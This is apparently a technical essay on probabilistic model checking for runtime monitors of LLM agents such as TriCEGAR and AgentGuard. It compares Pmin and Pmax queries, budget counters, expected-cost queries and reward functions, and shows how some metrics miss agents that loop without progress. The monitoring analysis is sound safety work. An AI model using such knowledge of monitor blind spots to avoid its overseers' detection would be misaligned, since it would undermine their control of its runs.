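Interval iteration gives value iteration a sound stopping rule by running two copies of it, one that starts from 0 and approaches the answer from below and one that starts from 1 and approaches it from above. The computation can stop once the two values differ by less than 2ε, because their midpoint is then within ε of the answer. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no such rule until about a decade earlier, when two groups independently found this one.

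If the bug-fixing agent always writes fixes, the bounds on its probability of success from *Explore* are:

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.658 |
| 18 | 0.6517 | 0.6524 |

The gap between the bounds after *n* rounds is the probability that the run has not finished after *n* steps. In the polling example, the gap is still 0.9996 after one round, so interval iteration would not stop there.

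With `search` back in the model, the two bounds no longer meet. The upper bound for *Explore* starts at 1, and `search` leads back to *Explore* with certainty, so the maximum over the two actions stays at 1 in every round. *Explore* and `search` form an end component, a part of the MDP in which some strategy can keep the run forever. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) guarantees that the two bounds meet, but only for MDPs with no end components apart from the target and a state that cannot reach it. Merging each end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that lead out of it solves the problem. Here this means deleting `search`, which leaves the maximum probability of reaching the target unchanged because searching never improves the agent's chances.

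The guarantee can make the computation slower. Interval iteration needed about 300,000 rounds in both tools on the small MDP from Quatmann and Katoen's test. Their method derives the bounds from the probability of reaching the target within *n* steps and the probability of being undecided after *n* steps. It was about 20 per cent faster on average over their benchmarks.

A runtime monitor can often avoid the problem. A model with a few dozen or a few hundred abstract states is small enough to solve with linear equations or linear programming. With a larger model, the monitor may only need to determine which side of a threshold the probability is on, so it can stop as soon as both bounds are on the same side. In the example above, five rounds are enough to determine whether Pmax(success) exceeds 0.5. None of these methods corrects errors in the transition probabilities that the monitor has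 learned from traces.

### What the four queries tell a monitor

Pmax(success) is the chance of success if the agent makes the best choices available in the model. If this value is low, no choice of tools would make success likely, so the monitor has a reason to stop the run or hand the task to a person. A high value shows only that a good strategy exists, and the agent may not follow it.

Pmin(success) is the probability of success when the agent makes the worst possible choices. If it is high, the monitor does not need to intervene, whichever tools the agent picks. In *Explore* it is 0 because the agent might search forever. The model allows this, but the value hardly distinguishes a promising run from a bad one, since any state with a harmless action that leads back to the same state also has a value of 0. A step limit does not raise this minimum, but it changes how endless searching is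 classified.

Pmax(failure) is the probability of failure under the worst choices, so a low value is reassuring. From *Explore* it is 0.348, which means that no strategy for choosing between `write_fix` and `search` makes failure more likely than that. A high value is harder to interpret, because the agent might never follow the strategy that produces it.

Pmin(failure) is the probability of failure if the agent makes the best choices. From *Patched* it is 0.1, since the agent has to run the tests and one test run in ten ends in a terminal error. A high value means the agent can no longer avoid the risk by choosing its tools well. A value of 0, as in *Explore*, means only that the agent has some way to avoid failure.

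### Are the published bounds conservative?

The TriCEGAR prototype computes Pmax(success) and Pmin(failure). Koohestani and colleagues correctly describe Pmax and Pmin as upper and lower envelopes over the possible tool-selection strategies. Whatever rule the agent uses to pick its tools, its probability of failure in the model lies between Pmin(failure) and Pmax(failure). They also write that Pmax and Pmin can serve as "conservative risk indicators", but both values the prototype computes are best cases, so neither puts an upper limit on the probability of failure.

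In the example, the two queries return a success probability of 0.652 and a failure probability of 0 from *Explore*. No strategy achieves both, so the results don't mean that the agent will probably succeed and cannot fail. If the agent always writes fixes, it succeeds with probability 0.652 and fails with probability 0.348. The failure probability of 0 comes from searching forever, which never succeeds.

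The second query may also add little to the first. A strategy that succeeds with probability Pmax(success) fails with probability at most 1 − Pmax(success), so Pmin(failure) cannot exceed that value. If every strategy is certain to end in success or failure, Pmin(failure) equals it. Without `search`, for instance, Pmax(success) is 0.652 and Pmin(failure) is 0.348.

In verification, a conservative safety check normally uses the worst case. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) explains that a model checker tests an upper limit on a probability against the maximum over strategies, and a lower limit against the minimum. The statement `P<0.3 [ F "failure" ]` is therefore false in *Explore* because Pmax(failure) is 0.348, even though Pmin(failure) is 0.

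El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) were similarly cautious about transition probabilities in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*. Their agents collect flags in rooms watched by cameras, and one camera detects an agent with a probability between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on how the agent moves. They checked safety limits, such as a probability below 0.15 that all agents get caught, on a model with the highest detection probabilities, and targets such as reaching the goal on a model with the lowest. Computing Pmin for failure corresponds to using the optimistic model, the one with the lowest detection probabilities.

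TriCEGAR's choice is still conservative in the sense that it leads to fewer alarms. If the warning threshold on Pmin(failure) is 0.3 and the value is 0.4, every strategy in the model has at least a 0.4 probability of failure, so the warning does not depend on guessing which tool the agent will use next. A monitor that applied the same threshold to Pmax(failure) would warn in *Explore*, at the start of every run, and developers would probably soon ignore it.

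Pmin(failure) is also the right quantity if the monitor can control the agent's choices, for example by blocking some tools. It is then the probability of failure that remains under the best possible control. Forejt and colleagues list control and unknown behaviour among the uses of open choices in an MDP. Koohestani and colleagues use them for unknown behaviour, and under that reading a low Pmin(failure) gives no assurance that the run is safe.

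The value can also jump when the model gains a rare transition. Suppose that one `search` call in 100 from *Explore* ends in a terminal error instead of returning to *Explore*. An agent that searches forever now fails with probability 1, so its safest strategy is to write fixes. Pmin(failure) rises from 0 to 0.348, and Pmax(failure) rises from 0.348 to 1. Whether a rare event appears in the logs at all can therefore matter more than the exact values of the other probabilities.

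A better display would show both Pmin(failure) and Pmax(failure), with the strategy behind each. Storm can provide these strategies, and the tutorial by Volk and colleagues covers how to extract them. A developer who saw that the 0 came from searching forever would know not to be reassured by it.

### Leaving the choice open or averaging over it

ProbGuard's Markov chain averages over the agent's recorded choices, so ProbGuard gets a single probability and does not have to choose between a maximum and a minimum.

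An MDP becomes such a chain once someone fixes how often the agent picks each action. The probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ is then the sum, over the actions, of the frequency of the action times the probability that it leads to *s*′. The earlier agent, which could either test its work or submit it untested, had a 0.75 probability of success if it always tested and 0.5 if it submitted at once. Suppose in the logs it tested 80 per cent of the time. At each step from *working*, the chain then stays there with probability 0.48, succeeds with probability 0.34 and fails with probability 0.18. The probability of eventual success is 0.34/0.52, or about 0.654.

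Suppose that a new language model makes the agent test only 20 per cent of the time. Its real probability of success falls to 0.46/0.88, or about 0.523, but a chain learned from the old logs still gives 0.654. The MDP gives a range of 0.5 to 0.75 both before and after the change, which contains both values. The range is more robust because it does not depend on how often the agent tests. For the same reason, it cannot be used to detect that the agent has become worse.

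The Markov chain gives the probability that a run will succeed if the agent keeps choosing as it did in the logs, which is usually what someone wants from a forecast. The MDP gives the highest and lowest probabilities of success over all ways of choosing among the recorded tools, so it is suited to giving a guarantee or deciding which tools to block.

For the bug-fixing agent, the chain and the MDP can give sharply different results. If the agent searches 99 per cent of the time and writes a fix otherwise, the chain still gives a success probability of 0.652, since searching only delays the outcome. In the MDP, Pmin(success) is 0 because under one extreme strategy the agent never writes a fix. The chain's forecast is more useful in this case, at least if the run has no budget.

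The MDP leaves the agent's choice of action open, but TriCEGAR's actions do not include the arguments of a tool call, so the MDP's probabilities still depend partly on the agent. For example, the probability that `write_fix` produces a patch that applies depends on the code the agent writes. If a new LLM writes worse patches, the recorded probabilities are out of date in both models, and the true chance of success may lie outside the MDP's range.

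A developer can compute both the chain's value and the MDP's range from the same logs. TriCEGAR already counts the tool calls made in each abstract state. These counts give the agent's observed strategy, and applying that strategy to the MDP produces the chain. A monitor could then report the chain's value as its forecast and the MDP's range as a measure of how much the probability depends on the agent's next choices.

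## Budgets, time limits and endless loops

Pmin(failure) from *Explore* is 0 because the bug-fixing agent can call `search` forever, so a monitor that warns when this value gets too high gives no warning while the agent loops. This is a serious gap, because Koohestani and colleagues list loops without progress among the failures that a runtime monitor should handle. Real runs end, if only because time or money runs out. An engineer can account for this by storing the remaining budget in the model's states, putting a limit in the query, or computing the expected cost of a run.

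### A counter in the state

In PRISM, a second module can count the remaining tool calls:

```
module budget
  b : [0..4] init 4;   // tool calls left
  [write_fix] b>0 -> (b'=b-1);
  [search]    b>0 -> (b'=b-1);
  [run_tests] b>0 -> (b'=b-1);
  [out]       b=0 -> true;
endmodule
label "exhausted" = b=0 & s<2;
```

Commands with the same action name in different modules happen together, so each tool call lowers `b` by 1, and no call is possible once `b` is 0. If `b` is 0 and the agent has neither succeeded nor failed, the state is a budget state, and the `out` command makes it absorbing. The PRISM FAQ recommends a similar extra module for recording that some action has occurred. Unlike the budget module, which also blocks further calls, that module doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

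The counter makes the model larger. With a budget of four calls, the example grows from 4 states to 16. A model with *n* states and a budget of *B* calls has at most *n* × (*B* + 1) states, so 100 abstract states and 50 calls give at most 5,100. Counting 100,000 tokens one at a time would give about 10 million states, but counting them in blocks of 1,000 gives only 10,100. Each separate budget multiplies the number of states again, so 50 calls and 100 blocks of tokens together give about 515,000.

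*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) uses the same construction to decide whether one strategy can simultaneously meet several probabilistic limits on accumulated sums. It keeps the model's size exponential, rather than doubly exponential, by merging histories that lead to the same state and sums. The counter also needs a maximum value. Volk and colleagues warn that an unbounded counter can make the state space infinite, in which case the program that builds the model may never finish.

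TriCEGAR can log a step counter, but the learned model may not keep its exact value. If the decision tree splits the counter only at 30 steps, the model does not distinguish step 31 from step 49, so it cannot represent when a budget of 50 steps runs out. Adding an exact counter after learning the transition probabilities avoids this problem and needs no extra data. However, this assumes that the agent behaves the same way with 2 steps left as with 40, which may be false for an agent that can see its budget.

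### Four tool calls left

Let *x*ₙ(*s*) be the maximum probability of success from state *s* with *n* calls left. It is 0 in both working states when *n* = 0, and otherwise

*x*ₙ(Explore) = max{0.3 · *x*ₙ₋₁(Explore) + 0.6 · *x*ₙ₋₁(Patched), *x*ₙ₋₁(Explore)}

*x*ₙ(Patched) = 0.4 · *x*ₙ₋₁(Explore) + 0.5.

The two terms in the maximum are the values of `write_fix` and `search`. The results are:

| Calls left | From *Explore* | From *Patched* |
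|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.489 | 0.656 |

The agent cannot succeed from *Explore* with one call because it has to write a fix and then test it. With four calls, its highest probability of success is 0.3 × 0.39 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.489.

Every run now ends in success, a terminal error or exhaustion within four calls. The minimum probability of error or exhaustion is therefore 1 − 0.489 = 0.511. This is the same complement rule as for safety, and it also holds under a step limit, as Cano Córdoba notes in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). The PRISM query is:

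```
Pmin=? [ F "failure" | "exhausted" ]
```

If the agent's first call is `search`, the value rises to 0.61. It rises to 0.70 after a second search and to 1 after a third, because the one remaining call cannot produce a tested fix. A monitor with a threshold of 0.65 would warn after the second search.

### Why exhaustion needs its own label

If a single failure label covers both budget violations and terminal errors, as Koohestani and colleagues suggest, Pmin(failure) is 0.511. If the label covers only terminal errors, it is still 0, because the agent can spend all four calls on searching. The two extreme strategies show the difference:

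| Strategy | Success | Terminal error | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write fixes | 0.489 | 0.278 | 0.233 |
| Always search | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With separate labels for exhaustion and terminal errors, we can compute the probability of each, which we could not recover from a combined label. We can also compute the probability that either occurs by joining the labels with "or" in a query. Adding the separate minima does not give the combined minimum, because no single strategy achieves both the minimum probability of exhaustion (0.233) and that of a terminal error (0).

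The distinction between exhaustion and terminal error affects what the monitor should do next. In *Patched* with one call left, the run ends in success with probability 0.5, in a terminal error with probability 0.1, and in exhaustion with probability 0.4. Two more calls would raise the maximum probability of success to 0.62. If the remaining 0.5 were all terminal error, extra calls would not improve the chance of success.

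### Putting the limit in the query

A step limit doesn't need a counter in the model. On the original four-state model, the following query also gives 0.489:

```
Pmax=? [ F<=4 "success" ]
```

The model checker computes this with four rounds of value iteration, so the limit adds computing time but no states. The monitor tracks how many calls remain, so it can lower the limit in the query after each one. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the minimum probability of error or exhaustion. The counter is still useful when the model has to represent different behaviour after the budget runs out, such as handing the task to a person.

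Each step in this model is a tool call, so `F<=4` limits the number of calls, not seconds. If calls differ in price or duration, the engineer can attach either value to each transition and limit the total. Storm accepts such queries in the form `Pmax=? [ F{"cost"}<=8 "success" ]`. Suppose `write_fix` costs 3 cents, `run_tests` costs 1 cent, and 8 cents are left. After writing a fix, the agent has 5 cents left, and its maximum probability of success is 0.30 in *Explore* and 0.62 in *Patched*. The answer is therefore 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.462.

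These queries depend on the spread of the costs as well as their average. If a test run costs 1 cent half the time and 9 cents otherwise, a model that charges 5 cents every time gives the wrong probability of staying within 8 cents. The model has to include the two prices as separate random outcomes. The same applies to test suites whose running time varies.

The best choice can also depend on how much budget is left. The earlier agent could either test its work or submit it untested. With one step left, submitting is better (0.5 against 0.3), but with two, testing first and then submitting is better (0.6 against 0.5). A rule based only on the state *working* can't make the better choice in both cases. Volk and colleagues note that cost-bounded queries therefore need strategies with memory, which Storm represents as finite-state machines. If the model contains a counter, the counter provides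 this memory.

### The smallest sufficient budget

An operator may want to know how large a budget should be. Volk and colleagues address a similar question for a children's board game in which players must pick 16 pieces of fruit before a raven arrives. They compute and plot the maximum probability of winning within *k* rounds for every *k* from 0 to 40. The maximum probability without a limit is 0.631, and the plot shows how close players can get to it within each number of rounds.

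Reading such a curve in the other direction gives a quantile. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, define it as the smallest cost limit within which a run reaches the target with at least a required probability. For the bug-fixing agent starting in *Explore*, with each call costing 1, the quantiles are:

| Required probability of success | Smallest budget |
|---|---|
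| 0.50 | 5 calls |
| 0.60 | 7 calls |
| 0.65 | 15 calls |
| 0.70 | none |

The probability of success can't reach 0.70 under any budget, because its maximum without a limit is 0.652. Extra calls add little near that maximum. The fifth call raises the probability by 0.051, and the fifteenth raises it by less than 0.001.

Ummels and Baier give an exponential-time algorithm for MDPs. For Markov chains, they show that pseudo-polynomial time is enough, which means that the running time depends on the numerical values of the costs, not just on their number of digits. The computation can therefore be much faster when costs are expressed in dollars rather than cents.

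For a fitted Markov chain, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for the probability of success within *d* steps:

*R*(*d*) = *e*ᵀ(*I* − *Q*^*d*)(*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*r*.

Here *Q* contains the transition probabilities between unfinished states, *r* contains each state's probability of moving directly to success, *e* selects the starting state, and *I* is the identity matrix. The gap between *R*(*d*) and the probability of eventual success shrinks roughly in proportion to ρ^*d*, where ρ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of *Q*. The paper uses this to derive a rule for how many steps are sufficient. If the bug-fixing agent always writes fixes, ρ is about 0.662, and the rule gives 13 calls for a gap of at most 0.01, although 11 are enough. The paper has tested its predicted curves only against synthetic traces.

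### Expected cost until the run ends

The expected cost summarises a run's use of resources in one number and needs no extra states. The engineer gives each tool call a cost of 1 in a structure called `"calls"` and might then try this query:

```
R{"calls"}min=? [ F "success" ]
```

The answer is infinity for every strategy, because the agent's probability of success is at most 0.652 and PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines the accumulated cost until a target as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. It describes this as a design choice, since a path that never reaches its target would normally keep accumulating cost, as it does when the cost is time. The definition still applies to the bug-fixing agent, even though the agent makes no more calls after a terminal error.

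Changing the target to `"success" | "failure"` fixes this. If the agent always writes fixes, the expected numbers of calls satisfy

*c*(Explore) = 1 + 0.3 · *c*(Explore) + 0.6 · *c*(Patched)

*c*(Patched) = 1 + 0.4 · *c*(Explore),

so *c*(Explore) = 1.6/0.46, or about 3.48 calls. Volk and colleagues use the same kind of target for the board game, where the run ends when either the players or the raven win. The expected length is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on the players' strategy.

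The average number of calls is a poor guide to whether a run will stay within its budget. The agent that always writes fixes needs 3.48 calls on average, but 23 per cent of its runs are unfinished after four. The average can also fall because the agent fails sooner. If `write_fix` caused a terminal error with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, and left the agent in *Explore* with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the expected number of calls would fall from 3.48 to 2.42, but the probability of success would also fall, from 0.652 to 0.455. A monitor should therefore show the expected number of calls next to the probability of success.

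### AgentGuard's expected-cycles query

Koohestani proposes an expected-cost query for RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent whose runs end in `Fix_Success` or `Fix_Failed`. AgentGuard would estimate a run's time and cost by computing the expected number of cycles to completion (`Emin=?`). A very high value would suggest that the agent is looping and that the run should be terminated automatically when it is over budget.

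The short form `Emin=?` doesn't specify the target. "Completion" should mean reaching either terminal state. If the target were `Fix_Success` alone, the value would be infinite whenever every strategy has some chance of failing, and a monitor would report an ordinary risk of failure as an endless loop.

A bigger problem is that the minimum expected cost, `Emin`, misses loops that the agent could leave but doesn't. According to PRISM's FAQ, the minimum expected cost is finite exactly when the maximum probability of reaching the target is 1, and the maximum expected cost is finite exactly when the minimum probability is 1. In the bug-fixing model, `search` therefore makes the maximum cost infinite. The minimum stays at 3.48 however often the agent has searched, because the agent could always start writing fixes. A high `Emin` shows that even the shortest route to an ending is long.

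A Markov chain with the agent's observed tool frequencies is better at detecting aimless searching. If the agent searches 99 per cent of the time in *Explore* and writes a fix otherwise, the expected number of calls is about 219. Its probability of eventual success is still 0.652, but its probability of success within a budget of 50 calls is only about 0.13. An operator could notice the problem from either the 219 expected calls or the 0.13, and the 0.13 also shows how much the searching lowers the chance of success within the budget.

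Koohestani also suggests the query `Pmax=? [ G !"write_fix" ]` for the probability that the agent never writes a fix. PRISM's properties mainly describe states, so if `write_fix` is an action, the model needs a flag that records its first use. In the MDP, the answer from *Explore* is 1, because the agent may search forever. In the chain with 99 per cent searching, the answer is 0, because the agent eventually tries a fix. The query is more useful with a limit on the number of calls. In the same chain, the probability that the agent makes 50 calls without writing a fix is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

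Budget monitoring therefore sometimes uses rewards. A limit on steps needs only a counter or a bound in the query, but a limit on money and an expected cost both need numbers attached to states or transitions and summed over the run. PRISM's *Costs and rewards* calls these numbers rewards, even when they represent costs. Here they are measurements, such as the price of a call or the time it took, so nobody has to decide how much a passed test is worth.

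## Target sets compared with reward functions

AgentGuard's formal model includes rewards for test results. Koohestani defines the agent's MDP as a tuple (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, γ), where *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ with action *a*, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Example rewards are +3 for a newly passing test, −5 for a regression (a test that used to pass and now fails) and an unspecified "large reward" for completing the task. TriCEGAR, AgentGuard's successor, makes the reward function optional, and Koohestani and colleagues mention it "exclusively for completeness".

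None of AgentGuard's example queries uses the +3 or the −5. Even the query for the expected number of cycles needs only a value of 1 per cycle. A developer who follows the paper therefore has to decide whether the monitor should use the +3 and the −5 at all.

### Reachability as a total reward

Reachability is a special case of expected reward. Suppose the model pays 1 when a run first enters the target set and 0 at every other step, and let *N* be the total over the whole run. *N* is 1 if the run ever enters the target and 0 if it never does, so its expected value is

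E[*N*] = 1 · P(F target) + 0 · (1 − P(F target)) = P(F target).

If the run starts inside the target, the start counts as the first entry. The argument holds for every fixed strategy, so the highest expected total over all strategies is Pmax and the lowest is Pmin. The expected total over only the first *n* steps is the probability of reaching the target within *n* steps.

The equations match too. For an absorbing target, the expected total *v* from any state outside it satisfies

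*v*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) · (*r*(*s*, *s*′) + *v*(*s*′)).

If *s*′ is in the target, the bracket is 1 + 0, because the run earns no more reward after it first enters the target. Otherwise the bracket is 0 + *v*(*s*′). These are the same linear equations as for the reachability probability, so the value for the bug-fixing agent that always writes fixes is again 0.30/0.46, or about 0.652.

The reward must count only the first entry to *Success*. Suppose the agent could leave *Success*, break the tests, and return to *Success* with probability 0.5 each time. Rewarding every entry would then give an expected total of 0.652 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or about 1.30, which is not a probability. The total must also cover the whole run. PRISM's reward accumulated until success is infinite here, as the previous section showed, because some runs never succeed.

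A developer who writes a label has already chosen an undiscounted reward function whose only values are 0 and 1. The dispute is over whether to add other values and whether the result can still be interpreted as a probability.

### Discounting

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, usually discounts. With γ = 0.9 and no discount on the first step, success at step *t* earns 0.9^(*t* − 1). For the agent that always writes fixes, the equations become

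*v*(Explore) = 0.9 · (0.3 · *v*(Explore) + 0.6 · *v*(Patched))

*v*(Patched) = 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.4 · *v*(Explore),

so *v*(Explore) = 0.27/0.5356, or about 0.504. A monitor that treated this as the chance of success and warned below 0.6 would raise an alarm at the start of every run, although the model gives each run a 0.652 chance.

Discounting can also reverse a ranking. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that succeeds at step 1 with probability 0.6 scores 0.600, and an agent that succeeds at step 5 with probability 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.525. The second agent scores lower, although it is better for anyone who can wait five steps.

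The 0.504 is the probability of succeeding before being switched off, if someone switches off the unfinished agent with probability 0.1 after every step. A run survives long enough to succeed at step *t* with probability 0.9^(*t* − 1), which is exactly the discount. Discounting at 0.9 is therefore equivalent to a random limit on the number of steps. Few operators have such a limit, and a fixed limit of five calls would not change the second agent's 0.8.

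Discounting has technical advantages. The `search` loop caused trouble earlier because searching did not reduce the value. With a discount, each search multiplies the remaining value by 0.9, so writing a fix is strictly better and the Bellman equations have only one solution. Value iteration also has a simple stopping rule, because at γ = 0.9 the remaining error is at most nine times the largest change in the last round. An engineer who wants a probability of success can get similar benefits from interval iteration or a step limit, without replacing that probability with a discounted value.

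### Adding success and failure together

A common reward function pays +1 for success and −1 for failure. Two quite different agents can then get the same score:

| Agent | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If failure means a deleted database, A and B should be treated differently, because A needs a restriction on its tools while B may only need a larger budget. Raising the failure penalty to −2 separates their scores, with −0.05 for A and 0.30 for B, but creates new ties. For example, an agent that succeeds with probability 0.50 and fails with probability 0.10 now has the same score as B.

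*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves through a 4 × 3 grid with a goal worth +1 and a fire worth −1, and slips sideways in 35 per cent of its moves. The designers wanted the agent to be extremely cautious. Next to the fire, it should steer in a safe direction and wait for a slip to carry it forward. Over 50 training runs, the usual rewards of +1 and −1 produced strategies close to the intended ones but not identical to them. A reward function computed to produce the intended strategies quickly led the agent to one of them.

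Adding the numbers together causes the problem, so keeping them separate can avoid it. A reward function can return a list of numbers instead of one, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic strategies can be characterised by some reward function of this kind. Separate labels for success and failure apply the same idea with only two numbers. Each label corresponds to its own reward of 1s and 0s, and the monitor reports both totals.

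### Partial credit

With AgentGuard's example reward values, an agent that makes six tests pass, breaks another and then gives up scores 6 × 3 − 5 = 13. Under a success label, the same run scores 0 because the task is unfinished.

A reward for completion is meant to keep such runs from scoring well, but it may have to be very large. Suppose the agent can either collect 13 points for certain without finishing, or take a risky route that completes the task with probability 0.2 and otherwise earns nothing. If completion is worth 50 points, the risky route has an expected score of only 10. Completion must be worth more than 65 points for the risky route, the only one that can succeed, to have the higher expected score.

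Suppose partial credit lies between −10 and 18 points in every run, a range of 28. For the score to always rank a strategy higher when its probability of success is at least 0.01 greater, completion must be worth more than 28/0.01 = 2,800 points. The score is then nearly proportional to the probability of success, and partial credit only affects the ranking of strategies whose probabilities of success are almost equal.

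Abel and colleagues recall an older distinction between two roles of reward. Reward can define the task, and it can provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. Partial credit serves the second role, because an untrained agent that almost never completes a task learns little from a reward given only at the end. A monitor does not train the agent, so it does not need partial credit.

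### Shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards. Abel and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues with potential-based shaping, a form that keeps the optimal strategy the same. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′. Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate potentials cancel, so the additions along a run sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If every final state has potential 0, shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(first state), to every run that ends, so the order of the strategies cannot change.

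AgentGuard's values do not have this form. Breaking a test and repairing it returns the agent to where it was, so a potential would give a total of 0, but AgentGuard gives −5 + 3 = −2. The agent therefore can't gain points by repeating this loop, whereas with +5 for a repair and −3 for a break it would gain 2 points per round. The bigger difference is that under AgentGuard's values an agent keeps its points when it stops before finishing. With a potential of 3 per newly passing test, the agent that gained six tests and broke one would have 15 points and lose all 15 when it stopped, leaving the correct score of 0.

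This correction does not apply to runs that never end. If *Explore* has a potential of 0.8, both final states have a potential of 0, and there is no discount, an agent that always writes fixes has an expected score of 0.652 − 0.8 = −0.148. An agent that searches forever never moves to another state and scores 0, so shaping has made endless searching the best strategy. A step limit solves this problem if the budget state also has potential 0, because the searching agent then ends with −0.8. Discounting also solves it.

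Even correct shaping changes the values a monitor would read. If *Patched* has potential 0.5 and the other states 0, the value of *Patched* falls from 0.761 to 0.261, although the best strategy and the agent's chances stay the same. This does not affect a program that only picks the best action, but one that compares the value with a threshold has to add the potential back first.

### Quality and trade-offs

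A yes-or-no label also discards information about quality. Suppose an agent produces a clean fix with probability 0.40 and a messy one that passes the tests with probability 0.25. After an update, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.55. The probability of success is 0.65 both times, but if a clean fix scores 1, a messy one 0.6 and a failure 0, the expected quality falls from 0.55 to 0.43.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores the runs of software agents in this graded way. A model judges each completed run against a list of criteria, and the total is a weighted sum between 0 and 1. A failed run can score higher than another if it got closer to the faulty code, as can a successful run if it was more disciplined. Several labels could partly replace such a score. In the example above, the expected quality is 0.6 times the probability of any fix plus 0.4 times the probability of a clean one, so two target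 sets are enough. A reward is more natural when there are dozens of quality levels or when quality depends on the whole course of the run.

Rewards are also hard to avoid when the monitor has to act. Suppose success has value *V*, failure has value −*L*, stopping now has value 0, and a run that continues will end in either success or failure. Continuing with success probability *p* is worthwhile if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* is positive, that is, if *p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*). A threshold of 0.9 is therefore right only if a failure is nine times as bad as a success is good. Anyone who sets a threshold makes this judgement, even if unknowingly. With target sets, operators can make it after the model checker has computed the probabilities, so two operators who value the outcomes differently can use the same forecast.

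The alternative to continuing also has a value. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) points out that abandoning a run gives up its remaining chance of success, while the replacement gets only what is left of the budget. In *Patched*, with two calls left, the bug-fixing agent succeeds with probability 0.50. A monitor that restarts every run below 0.6 would replace it with a new run that has two calls and a 0.30 chance, lowering the probability of success even though the forecast was correct.

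### What Markov rewards can express

Some goals cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues call such a function a Markov reward. They define a task as a set of acceptable strategies, a partial ranking of strategies, or a partial ranking of runs, and prove that for each kind there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four strategies are acceptable, one per direction, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others.

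A smaller case, modelled on another of their examples, shows why. A coding agent installs two packages in sequence, using `pip` or `conda` for each. Mixing the tools causes conflicts, so the acceptable strategies are `pip` twice and `conda` twice. If the state before the second installation does not record the first choice, a Markov reward must score the two choices separately, say *p*₁ for `pip` or *c*₁ for `conda` the first time, and *p*₂ or *c*₂ the second. The scores of the two acceptable strategies then add up to *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *c*₁ + *c*₂, as do the scores of the two mixed ones, so the acceptable strategies cannot both score higher than both mixed ones.

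A target set on the same states is a special case of a Markov reward, so it fails on the same example, which therefore gives no reason to prefer target sets. The fix is again to record the first choice in the state.

Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare. In small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable strategies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the strategies in a set differed more from each other. But random sets may not resemble what people want from agents. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also notes that one of the counterexamples compares strategies that differ only in a state neither of them ever reaches, a difference that would hardly matter to an operator.

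When a suitable reward exists, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Given a set of acceptable strategies, the algorithm first lists every strategy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then computes how often each strategy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted, and uses a linear program to find a reward that scores the acceptable strategies equally and the listed strategies lower. If no such reward exists, the algorithm reports that.

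A reward found in this way may work only in the environment it was found for. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If a monitor keeps relearning its transition probabilities, reward values that rank strategies correctly in last month's model may rank them wrongly in this month's. The reward of 1 on first entry avoids this problem because its expected total equals the reachability probability whatever the transition probabilities are.

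### Turning temporal goals into rewards

Researchers have also specified tasks for learning agents in temporal logic. Abel and colleagues list several such proposals, along with reward machines. A reward machine is a small automaton that reads the labels of each new state and outputs rewards on its own transitions. The deadline automaton from the section on target sets becomes a reward machine if it outputs −1 on entering *viol*. The expected total reward is then minus the probability of missing the deadline.

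Requirements on endless runs are harder to convert into rewards. For example, the requirement might be "*p* holds infinitely often", with a reward of 1 whenever *p* holds and a discount factor of 0.9. A run in which *p* holds for the first ten steps and never again violates the requirement but has a total discounted reward of about 6.51. A run in which *p* holds at every twentieth step forever satisfies it but has a total of about 0.15. A correct conversion gives a reward of 1 on reaching a good component, as in Fischer's example. This requires knowing the model's graph, which a model checker has and a learning agent usually lacks.

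### Learned scores for agent steps

Many current systems learn their scores from data. An outcome reward model scores a completed run. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and developers mostly use it to choose between candidate actions or to train the agent. A value function predicts the total reward still to come. If the only reward is 1 for success, this prediction is again the probability of success.

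The model in *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) scores an action by the probability that the agent will succeed after taking it, if the agent continues with its usual strategy. When the outcome is 0 or 1, ProbGuard-style Markov chains estimate the same kind of quantity by counting transitions between abstract states. The learned model instead takes the history as text, so nobody has to design an abstraction or assume that the future depends only on the current abstract state.

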